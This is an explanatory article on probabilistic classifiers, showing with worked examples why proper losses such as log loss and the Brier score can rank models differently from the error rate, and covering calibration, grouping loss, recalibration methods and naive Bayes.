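# Probabilistic classifiers: why accurate probabilities and a low error rate can come apart

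## What does a probabilistic classifier output, and how are its probabilities and its labels scored?

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not. A probabilistic classifier first gives every class a probability, and a simple rule then turns the probabilities into one label. Some users want only the label, for example to sort mail into folders. Others need the probabilities themselves. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) lists screening, triage and pricing among the settings where predicted probabilities are used directly to make decisions. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that the probabilities may also go to a second computer system or to a human reader.

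The usual measure of a classifier's labels is the error rate, the share of cases whose label is wrong (accuracy is one minus the error rate). Its probabilities are scored with penalties called proper losses, most commonly log loss and the Brier score. A model with better probabilities often makes fewer errors, but not always, and one model can be far better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

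### From features to a label

The features of a case, written x, are the information available about it. Its class, written y, is either 1 or 0 when there are two classes. For example, x might be the number of hours a week a student studies for a course, with class 1 meaning that the student passes. Talent, health and luck matter too, so one student may pass and another fail with the same x. The true class probability η(x) is the probability that a case with features x belongs to class 1. Suppose η(x) = x/(10 + x) in this example, so half of the students who study 10 hours pass, as do three quarters of those who study 30.

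Training fits a classifier to past cases, each with features and a known class. This produces a function p(x), the predicted probability, which is the model's estimate of η(x). The past cases don't show η(x) directly, only who passed and who failed.

Ferrer and Ramos note that the true probabilities η are never available outside simulations. They also consider a true distribution of the data ill-defined, and prefer the term "reference distribution" for what the evaluator builds from a dataset and some modelling assumptions. The distinction makes little difference to the mathematics, since any reference distribution can serve as η. It matters more when estimating how close a real model is to the best possible one.

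The usual way to get a label is the argmax rule, which picks the class with the highest predicted probability. With two classes, it picks class 1 when p(x) is above 1/2 and class 0 when p(x) is below 1/2. If the rule used the true probability η(x) instead of p(x), no other rule would make fewer errors on average. At any given x, picking class 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and picking class 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so class 1 is less likely to be wrong exactly when η(x) is above 1/2. The error rate is the average probability of error over all x, so a rule that minimizes that probability at every x also minimizes the error rate.

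The label that the argmax rule picks from η is the Bayes label. Its error rate is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average over x of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}

The same argument holds for more than two classes, and the Bayes label at x is wrong with probability one minus the largest class probability. The argument assumes that all wrong labels are equally bad. If one kind of mistake is worse than another, the best threshold with two classes is no longer 1/2.

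In the student example, the Bayes label is "pass" above 10 hours of study and "fail" below. Its error rate, the Bayes error, depends on who takes the course. If everyone studies exactly 10 hours, the Bayes error is 1/2, the same as guessing at random. If study hours are spread evenly between 0 and 40, it is about 0.31. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve with a given set of features on a given population. A better algorithm cannot lower it, but better data can. Adding earlier grades as a feature, for example, might lower it here.

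Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give two practical reasons to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error rate. If the best existing model is already close to it, further work on that model is wasted, and if a model appears to beat it, the training data may have included the test data. In principle, one can estimate the Bayes error by averaging min{η, 1 − η} over the test cases, using the votes of human labellers in place of η. Researchers gathered about 50 votes per image for the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The resulting estimate was higher than the error rate that one neural network actually achieved, which could not happen if the votes matched the true probabilities. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the labelling. The voters saw shrunken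 photographs, while the original labels were in effect based on the full-sized ones, so the votes show more uncertainty than they should.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, (p − y)². It comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the scoring system and no longer saying what they thought would happen. He worked through ten forecasts made over a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another does best, on his score, to announce a 30% chance of rain every day. Compare that with a forecaster who announces 0% every day. The argmax rule turns both sets of forecasts into "no rain" ten times over, so both forecasters are wrong on three days out of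 ten. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30. (Brier himself added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. It equals −ln p if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0. It also dates from the early 1950s and, under the name cross-entropy, is now the standard loss for training classifiers. The table compares the penalties for a single two-class case.

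| Probability given to the class that occurred | Log loss | Brier score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.713 | 0.260 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.810 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 | 1 |

When the probability assigned to the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the log loss grows almost seventyfold, but the error stays at 0. If the probability then falls to 0.49, the error rises to 1, although the losses on the probabilities hardly change.

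Log loss also has no upper limit. A model that gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and its average stays infinite however good its other predictions are. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, using day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have an infinite average log loss, against 0.587 for Trinity College Dublin's. Yet the Korean forecasts have a slightly lower error rate (0.273 against 0.275) and a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193). The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to penalise tiny probabilities this severely. Whether it is unacceptable depends on how the forecasts will be used, since a bookmaker, for example, can be ruined by stating a probability of exactly zero.

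What the Brier score and log loss have in common is that honesty pays. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. This is the definition in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, except that they count a high score as good where a loss counts a low one. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the true probability is η and the report is p, the expected score is

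η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p²
= (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The reported probability p does not affect η(1 − η), and (p − η)² is zero only when p = η, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A model's excess loss is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any classifier with the same features could reach. For the Brier score, the excess at each x is (p − η)². For log loss, it is η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − p)), which is also zero only when p = η.

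*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, gives the absolute difference |p − y| as an example of a loss that, unlike the squared difference, is not proper at all. If η = 0.55, reporting the true probability of 0.55 gives an expected absolute loss of 0.495, while reporting 1 lowers it to 0.45, so the absolute difference rewards exaggerated probabilities.

The error rate, treated as a penalty on p, is proper but not strictly proper. It is proper because a model that reports η gets the Bayes label, and no other label has a lower expected error. It is not strictly proper because every other p on the same side of 1/2 gets the same label. If η = 0.55, predictions of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.99 all lead to class 1 and are all wrong 45% of the time. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that such a score does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Buja, Stuetzle and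 Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, therefore treat class probability estimation and classification as different problems. Estimating class probabilities means approximating η(x) everywhere, while classification only requires finding the region where η(x) is above the threshold. A model can get that region right even if its estimates of η inside it are very poor.

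Calibration is a further standard for probabilities, and it differs from accuracy, though the words are often used as synonyms. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast value. One can check this only over many forecasts. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reprint a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck checked 123 rain forecasts this way. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that put its chance at 40 to 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration compares predictions with outcomes among cases that received the same prediction, whatever their features. It is therefore a weaker condition than p(x) = η(x), as Ushio and colleagues stress. A proper loss measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate likely cases from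 unlikely ones.

### Two models that the measures rank in opposite order

Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. In the uncertain cases η is 0.55, and in the clear cases it is 0.95. The Bayes label is class 1 for both, and the Bayes error is the average of 45% and 5%, which is 25%.

Model A predicts 0.48 for the uncertain cases and 0.95 for the clear ones. Model B predicts 0.56 and 0.70. On the uncertain cases, model A's expected log loss is

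−0.55 ln 0.48 − 0.45 ln 0.52 = 0.698

The true probability would give 0.688, so the excess is about 0.010. On the clear cases model A is exactly right and has no excess. Model B is nearly perfect on the uncertain cases, but on the clear ones its expected log loss is

−0.95 ln 0.70 − 0.05 ln 0.30 = 0.399

where the true probability would give 0.199.

| | η | Model A: p | Excess log loss | Error rate | Model B: p | Excess log loss | Error rate |
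|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.010 | 55% | 0.56 | 0.000 | 45% |
| Clear cases | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.201 | 5% |
| Average | | | 0.005 | 30% | | 0.100 | 25% |

Model A's excess log loss is about twenty times smaller than model B's. Its average excess Brier score is also smaller, at 0.002 compared with 0.031 for B. But model A mislabels 300 of every thousand cases, while model B mislabels 250, the fewest possible for any classifier using these features.

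This happens because Model A's probabilities are off by only 0.07, but in the uncertain cases that is enough to put them on the wrong side of 1/2. Model B's probabilities are off by 0.25 in the clear cases but stay on the right side. B is the better choice for anyone who acts only on the label. Anyone who sets prices should be wary of it, because its probability for class 0 in the clear cases is 30% when the true chance is 5%.

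Such disagreements also occur on ordinary data. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, compared two classifiers on a small public dataset that sorts 1,728 cars into four grades. One was a decision tree, a chain of tests on the features, and the other was a random forest, which averages many such trees. The tree had the higher accuracy, 0.9167 against 0.9039, but its log loss was about nine times worse, 3.0035 against 0.3350. The tree's log loss is almost exactly 36 times its error rate, and 36 is the penalty for giving the true class a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which common software substitutes for zero. Very probably, then, the tree gave almost every class a probability of 0 or 1, and its log loss is little more than its error rate multiplied by 36. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov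 Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026) reports that, on bridge-inspection data, methods with equal accuracy had log losses that differed by a factor of about ten.

The example of models A and B raises three questions. The first is whether perfect calibration would have prevented model A's wrong labels. Model A is slightly miscalibrated, since class 1 occurs in 55% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.48.

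Practitioners rarely train a classifier on the error rate directly, because a small change in p usually changes no label, so the error rate doesn't show which way to adjust the model. They minimise a surrogate loss instead, most often log loss, but many go back to counting errors when they evaluate the result. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class problems at the two conferences outside health care, and log loss appeared in fewer than 5% of papers. A procedure that minimises log loss would choose model A over model B, even though model A makes more errors.

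A model with p = η everywhere has both the lowest possible log loss and the lowest possible error rate, so reaching this optimum guarantees the fewest errors. Real models do not reach it, and sometimes they cannot, because the model family, the set of functions that training can choose from, does not contain η.

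## How can a well-calibrated classifier pick the wrong label?

A label can be wrong because it doesn't match the outcome or because it wasn't the most probable label. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%, the argmax rule picks "rain", and the day stays dry. The label was wrong, but it was the Bayes label, the best choice given the available information. Errors like this are due to chance, and together they make up the Bayes error. If the model instead picks "no rain", it has made a mistake even if the day stays dry, because that label raises the probability of error from 20% to 80%. Only labels that differ from the Bayes label push the error rate above the Bayes error.

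Calibration prevents some of these mistakes. If model A had been calibrated, it would have given its uncertain cases 0.55 instead of 0.48 and picked the right label. But calibration holds only on average over cases with the same predicted probability. If those cases differ, the best single label for the group can be wrong for many of them.

### The base-rate forecaster

The extreme case is a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. In Brier's ten-day example, the forecaster would give a 30% chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are the same on wet days as on dry ones. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the base rate is always a "reliable" forecast, the meteorologists' word for calibrated, though few people would call it informative.

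*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two kinds of case are equally common, one with η = 0.9 and the other with η = 0.1, and the model predicts 1/2 for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a prediction of 1/2 gives no reason to prefer either label. Whichever label the model picks, it is wrong half the time, compared with a Bayes error of 10%.

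Meteorologists have sometimes called a forecaster who always announces the base rate a "no skill" forecaster. The psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, thought this a little unfair. If b is the base rate, someone who always announces the same probability q gets an average Brier score of b(1 − b) + (q − b)², which is lowest (best) when q = b, so knowing b helps. A banker knows roughly what share of personal loans default, but most other people don't.

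The score b(1 − b) is also a useful baseline. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who saw different patients and have Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first looks better, but only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than a constant forecast, and the second did slightly better.

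Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that calibration does not test expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They would judge forecasters by the Brier score instead.

### Splitting a proper loss into its parts

Write c(p) for the share of class 1 among the cases that received the prediction p. This is also the average of η over those cases, and the model is calibrated if c(p) = p for every value it uses. Within one such group, the earlier two-line calculation for the Brier score holds with c in place of η, so the group's expected score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging over all groups gives

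expected Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The average of (p − c)² is the calibration error. The average of c(1 − c) is the refinement error, which is small when almost every group consists of a single class.

Part of the refinement error is nobody's fault, because outcomes are uncertain even for someone who knows η. The rest comes from putting cases with different η into the same group. To separate the two, note that the average of η² within a group is c² plus the variance of η. The average of η(1 − η) is therefore c − c² minus that variance, and rearranging gives

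c(1 − c) = variance of η in the group + average of η(1 − η) in the group

Averaged over the groups, the variance of η is the grouping loss, and what remains is the irreducible loss. The full split is

expected Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − η)² + average of η(1 − η)
= calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss depends only on the features and the population, so it is the same for every model. In the example with η = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the constant prediction of 1/2 has no calibration error. Its Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.09.

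Sources disagree about who first separated calibration from refinement. Yates credits the meteorologist Sanders (1963), while *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) credits Murphy (1972). Murphy's widely used 1973 variant rewrites the refinement error as b(1 − b) minus the average of (c − b)². A forecaster therefore gains by sorting cases into groups whose frequencies lie far from the base rate, and one who always predicts the base rate gains nothing. DeGroot and Fienberg covered every strictly proper loss for two classes in 1982, and Bröcker later covered any finite number of classes. Kull and Flach divided the refinement error into grouping loss and irreducible loss. The same split holds for log loss, with each squared difference replaced by the corresponding excess log loss.

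Kull and Flach illustrate the parts with eight cases and a model that uses only two values.

| Number of cases | Of these, in class 1 | η | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The model's Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.031 is calibration error, 0.031 is grouping loss and 0.188 is irreducible. (Kull and Flach sum the squared errors over both classes, as Brier did, so their figures are twice as large.) A second model that predicts 0.4 instead of 0.3 halves the calibration error to 0.016 and doesn't change the other parts. Yet both models pick the same labels and are wrong in three cases out of eight, which is the Bayes error, so neither the miscalibration nor the grouping loss causes any extra errors here.

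### A calibrated model that mislabels half its cases

Grouping can also raise the error rate. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, one with η = 0.9 and one with η = 0.3, and the model doesn't use the feature that distinguishes them. It predicts 0.6 for everyone.

| | η | p | Bayes label | Model's label | Bayes error | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High group | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
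| Low group | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | | | 20% | 40% |

Class 1 occurs in 60% of all cases, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.24, the sum of a grouping loss of 0.3² = 0.09 and an irreducible loss of 0.15. In a thousand cases it makes 400 errors, 50 in the high group and 350 in the low group. The Bayes labels would produce 200 errors, 50 in the high group and 150 in the low group.

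This model passes a calibration check. It gives each label a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them are, so its probabilities also predict its error rate correctly. The problem is visible only when the low group is examined separately.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a cancer-risk classifier with the same flaw. Of the people to whom it assigns a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, but the share could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. They also plot a calibrated classifier that predicts only 0.2 or 0.7 and still picks the Bayes label everywhere, although its predictions never equal the true probability. It picks the right labels because cases that share a prediction all have true probabilities on the same side of 1/2. Grouping loss leads to wrong labels only when cases with the same prediction have true probabilities on both sides.

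People often mistake calibrated probabilities for true ones. In an appendix, Perez-Lebel and colleagues collect examples of this from well-regarded works, including a textbook that states that probabilities should reflect the true likelihood of the event and then says calibration provides them.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each prediction p with g(p), where g is a map chosen after training. Practitioners fit the map on held-out cases, because fitting it on the training data makes the calibration look better than it is. The ideal map sends every p to c(p), which removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use this in *Rethinking Early Stopping* to describe refinement error as the lowest expected loss any recalibration map can reach.

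*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal map also gives the best labels of any rule that uses only p, if we pick class 1 when c(p) is above the threshold. For model A, the ideal map turns 0.48 into 0.55, and the error rate falls from 30% to 25%, the lowest possible. The ideal map changes nothing for the model that predicts 0.6 for everyone. No other map would do better, because any map gives both groups the same value and therefore the same label, and giving everyone class 0 would raise the error rate to 60%.

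Methods used in practice are more restricted than the ideal map. Temperature scaling, a standard method for neural networks, has a single adjustable number β. It raises every class probability to the power β and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^β / (p₁^β + p₂^β + … + p_K^β)

With β = 2, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With β = 1/2, they become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Values above 1 make the model more confident and values below 1 make it less so, but any positive β preserves the order of the classes and therefore the argmax. Temperature scaling can therefore greatly improve the log loss of an overconfident network without changing its error rate. Berta and colleagues count this among the method's advantages, since it means accuracy cannot fall. But for the same reason, temperature scaling cannot help model A, whose 0.48 stays below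 1/2 whatever the value of β.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. With two classes, it fits the non-decreasing map with the lowest loss on the held-out cases, which can move predictions across 1/2. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibrating with any non-decreasing map and then applying a threshold amounts to applying some other threshold to the original predictions. Anyone using model A could therefore keep its probabilities and lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, but they would still have to estimate c(p) to know that this is the right change.

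A non-decreasing map keeps the cases in the same order (apart from ties), which matters when the predictions are also used to rank them, but it can't always correct the labels. Yates mentions the absurd case of a stock analyst who announces even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) as the probability of a rise before days on which the market rises, and odd tenths before all other days. The argmax labels would be poor, but the refinement error is zero because each announced value always goes with the same outcome. Mapping even tenths to 1 and odd tenths to 0 would make every label right, which no non-decreasing map could do.

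Recalibration is guaranteed not to harm the labels if it uses the ideal map, which requires knowing c(p). A map fitted to few cases can move a prediction to the wrong side of 1/2.

### How many wrong labels come from each fault?

In the 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the expected utility lost by deciding with p instead of η, which would give the best decision. Their formulas apply even when some mistakes are worse than others. If a right label is worth 1 and a wrong label 0, the threshold is 1/2 and the regret equals the excess error. The formulas below cover this case.

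Regret has two parts. The calibration regret is what ideal recalibration would gain, and the grouping regret is the gap that remains between the recalibrated model and the Bayes labels. For the cases given prediction p,

calibration regret = 2|c(p) − 1/2| if p and c(p) call for different labels, and 0 otherwise

Model A's regret on the uncertain cases is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. These are half of all cases, so its overall regret is 0.05, which accounts for all of its excess error. Model B gave 0.70 to cases in which class 1 occurs 95% of the time, but it has no calibration regret because both numbers are above 1/2. It would have some at a threshold of 0.8, which lies between them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that only a calibrated model has zero calibration regret at every threshold, which is a good reason to want calibration when we don't yet know how harmful each kind of mistake will be.

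There is no such formula for the grouping regret in terms of the grouping loss, because the variance of η does not determine how many cases lie on the wrong side of 1/2. The paper therefore gives bounds. If G is the variance of η among the cases given p,

grouping regret ≥ 2(G − V) whenever G is larger than V

where V = (1 − c)(c − 1/2) if c is at least 1/2, and V = c(1/2 − c) if it is lower. V is the largest variance that η can have without any mislabelled cases. In the example where everyone gets 0.6, V is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and G is 0.09, so the regret must be at least 0.10. The actual regret is 0.20.

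The bound is lower than the actual figure because it has to hold for every population with the same average and variance. For instance, η could be 1 for 30% of the cases, 1/2 for 60% and 0 for the remaining 10%. The average is again 0.6 and the variance 0.09, but now only the last tenth gets a label worse than the alternative, and the regret is exactly 0.10. The corresponding upper bound is

grouping regret ≤ √(G + (c − 1/2)²) − |c − 1/2|

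which comes to 0.216, so the two-group example is close to the worst case.

Grouping loss can cause the most regret when c is close to 1/2. At c = 1/2, V is zero and any grouping loss produces some regret. The constant prediction of 1/2 for cases with η = 0.9 and η = 0.1 has a regret of 0.40, which equals the upper bound. When c is further from 1/2, miscalibration that changes the label usually causes more regret than grouping loss does.

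### Measuring the two parts on language tasks

Grouping loss is hard to measure because η is unknown. *Beyond calibration* takes cases with similar predictions, divides them into regions according to their features, and compares how often class 1 occurs in each region. If the frequency is 0.7 overall but 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, η must vary. The method uses one part of the data to choose the regions with a decision tree and another part to calculate the frequencies, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for real ones. It doesn't detect variation within a region, so it estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss.

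Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in BART, a language model they had trained further to judge whether a stated topic fits a question from Yahoo Answers. They found no evidence of it on the five topics used in that training, but they did find it on five new topics, both before and after isotonic recalibration.

In the 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues examined whether such estimates can predict how much a model's decisions would improve. They used six pre-trained hate-speech detectors, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Each threshold represents a different balance between missing hate speech and removing harmless posts. They estimated both parts of the regret for every combination, then tried nine ways of improving the model. Five were recalibration methods. The others were retraining the last layer, two forms of stacking (training a second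 model on the first one's internal features and its prediction), and their own method, which recalibrates within regions.

The estimated calibration regret predicted the gain from isotonic recalibration with a squared correlation of 0.88, while the usual measures of calibration error predicted it very poorly. This fits the theory, since a large calibration error is harmless if it changes no decisions. The estimated grouping regret predicted the extra gain from the four other methods over isotonic recalibration with a squared correlation of about 0.5. Calibration errors, the Brier score and a common measure of ranking quality had squared correlations of at most 0.1 with that extra gain. The sum of the two regret estimates predicted the total gain from retraining the last layer with a squared correlation of 0.83.

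Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods, including the more elaborate ones, and was at least ten times faster than any of them. Retraining the last layer and stacking improved decisions even more, because they use the features and not just the predicted probabilities. But stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

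Two of the six detectors were built for Portuguese and Tamil posts, and the datasets often differed from the models' training data, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on familiar data. Some of the 14 datasets are also mergers of others, so the results are not fully independent. Still, the ordinary calibration measures predicted the gains so poorly that it would be unwise to use them to decide whether a model's labels need repair.

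### Calibration within subgroups

In the two-group example, recalibration fails because the map takes only p as input, so an obvious remedy is to give it some information about x as well. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every subgroup that an algorithm can efficiently identify from the features, as well as over the whole population. The model that predicts 0.6 for everyone fails this test if the high and low groups are among the subgroups. To pass, it would have to predict 0.9 for the high group and 0.3 for the low group, which would cut its error rate from 40% to 20%.

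The region-based method in the 2025 paper takes a similar approach. It replaces each prediction with the frequency of class 1 among cases that had a similar original prediction and fall in the same region, using the regions found while estimating the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if these frequencies are exact, the new model is calibrated, has no more grouping loss than the old one, and leads to decisions at least as good as those from ordinary recalibration.

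The new predictions are at least as good, but they may not lower the error rate. Suppose one region holds 80% of the high group and 20% of the low group, and the other region holds the rest. The new predictions are 0.78 and 0.42, so the second region now gets class 0, and the error rate falls from 40% to 32%. With a 60/40 division, the new predictions are 0.66 and 0.54. The grouping loss is slightly lower, but both predictions are still above 1/2, so the error rate stays at 40%.

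Finer regions would separate the groups better, but each would contain fewer cases, so the estimate of its frequency would be less certain. In the hate-speech experiments, the method divided each band of similar predictions into at most five regions. It needed much less computation than stacking but produced a smaller improvement.

### Calibration with several classes

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things, and the weaker versions protect the labels less.

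Joint calibration applies to the whole vector of predicted probabilities. For example, among all cases that received the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three classes must occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If this holds for every vector, the argmax rule always picks the most common class among the cases with that vector, and wrong labels can come only from grouping cases under the same vector. But joint calibration is hard to check, because few cases share the same vector.

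Classwise calibration applies to each class separately. Of the cases given a probability of 0.3 for class 2, whatever their other probabilities were, 30% must belong to class 2. Top-class calibration, the weakest and most common version, applies only to the class that the argmax rule picks. Of the labels picked with a probability of 0.8, 80% must be right.

A model can pass the top-class test and still pick a different label than it would if all its probabilities were calibrated. Suppose it gives every case the vector (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), while the classes actually occur 40%, 10% and 50% of the time. It always picks class 1 with a probability of 0.40 and is right 40% of the time, so it is top-class calibrated. Picking class 3 every time would be right 50% of the time. The top-class test cannot detect this problem because it covers only the highest probability in each prediction. Temperature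 scaling would not fix it either, since class 1 would stay on top.

Top-class calibration also pools predictions across labels. If a model picks "cat" and "dog" equally often, each with a probability of 0.6, and 90% of its "cat" predictions and 30% of its "dog" predictions are right, it passes the test because its average accuracy is 60%.

In practice, researchers can often check only the top class. *Beyond calibration* does this for 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because there are too few test images of each class to check the classes separately. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks showed a substantial amount, and recalibration did not reduce it. After isotonic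 recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. These kinds seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition.

This is good evidence that a network's confidence can mislead on unfamiliar images even after recalibration. It is weaker evidence about the network's choice of labels, because with 200 classes, a label with only a 30% chance of being right may still be the Bayes label if every other class is less likely.

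## How much do errors in the probabilities matter for the label?

A model can get every label right despite large errors in its probabilities, as model B does, or get many labels wrong because of small errors, as model A does. Researchers noticed this in the 1990s while trying to explain why naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, worked so well. But a model with a small enough excess loss cannot have a large excess error.

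### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate clue. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in class 1 than in class 0. If the clues are independent within each class, then by Bayes' theorem the odds of class 1, η/(1 − η), equal the odds before seeing any clue multiplied by the likelihood ratio of every clue. Naive Bayes multiplies the ratios whether or not the clues are independent.

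Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a certain word occurs three times as often in spam. An email with this word has odds of 3 to 1 of being spam, so η = 0.75. Now suppose the word appears only in a stock phrase with four other words. The other four add no information, but naive Bayes counts the same clue five times. It calculates odds of 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or a probability of 0.996. Its expected log loss on such emails is 1.38, compared with 0.56 for the true probability and 0.69 for a prediction of 1/2. The label "spam" is still right, because counting a clue too often makes the odds more extreme but doesn't change which class they favor.

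When clues disagree, counting one of them twice can reverse the odds. Suppose one clue has a ratio of 2 in favour of class 1, and an independent clue has a ratio of 3 against it. The true odds are 2/3, so η = 0.40 and the Bayes label is class 0. If the first clue appears twice in the data under different names, naive Bayes calculates odds of 4/3, a probability of 0.57, and predicts class 1. This raises the probability of error from 40% to 60%. The predicted probability is off by 0.17, less than the 0.25 in the spam example, where the label was right.

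Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested naive Bayes on 28 public datasets, including medical records, credit applications and chess endgames. They compared it with a decision-tree learner (C4.5), a rule learner (CN2) and a method that compares new cases with stored ones (PEBLS). They split each dataset at random 20 times, using two thirds of the cases for training and the rest for testing. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, while the others averaged between 76.2% and 77.6%. It beat the decision trees on 19 datasets and lost on 9, sometimes badly. On the chess endgames, its accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 99.2% for the trees.

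Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between pairs of features and found a good deal of it in many of these datasets, which counts against near-independence as an explanation. The average dependence was also almost useless for predicting how naive Bayes would do compared with the other classifiers, with squared correlations of 0.04 or less.

Their own explanation starts from a clue that appears twice, as in the second example above. Let a be the probability of class 1 given the duplicated clue alone, and b the probability given the other clue alone, with equally common classes. The correct rule picks class 1 when

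b > 1 − a

while naive Bayes picks it when

b > (1 − a)² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

A ratio of 2 in favour means a = 2/3, which puts the two thresholds at 1/3 and 1/5. A ratio of 3 against means b = 1/4, which lies between them, so the two rules give different labels. But the thresholds are never far apart. If all combinations of a and b were equally likely, the rules would disagree in slightly under 10% of them.

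Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes picks the Bayes label in half of the volume of all possible combinations of true and estimated values. The theorem shows that independence is unnecessary for good labels. It doesn't show that naive Bayes usually picks them, since a coin toss would also be right half the time. The evidence for that comes from the datasets.

Naive Bayes can also fail systematically. Suppose a case belongs to class 1 if at least 8 of its 25 yes-or-no features are present. Even after training on every possible case, naive Bayes wrongly assigns class 1 to all cases with 6 or 7 features present. Moving the threshold can correct this kind of mistake, just as it corrected model A. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, choosing the threshold that gave the fewest training errors raised naive Bayes's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

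Correcting naive Bayes's false assumption that features are independent within each class does not always improve accuracy. Merging two features into one lets naive Bayes account for the dependence between them. On an artificial problem with six features, merging the two most dependent ones lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9%. Domingos and Pazzani therefore recommend judging such changes by their estimated effect on accuracy.

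### Bias and variance

A classifier trained on a different sample of cases would give somewhat different probabilities. At a given x, the bias is the distance between η and the average of p over possible training samples, and the variance measures the spread of p around that average. The expected squared error of p is the square of the bias plus the variance, so each adds to the error regardless of the size of the other.

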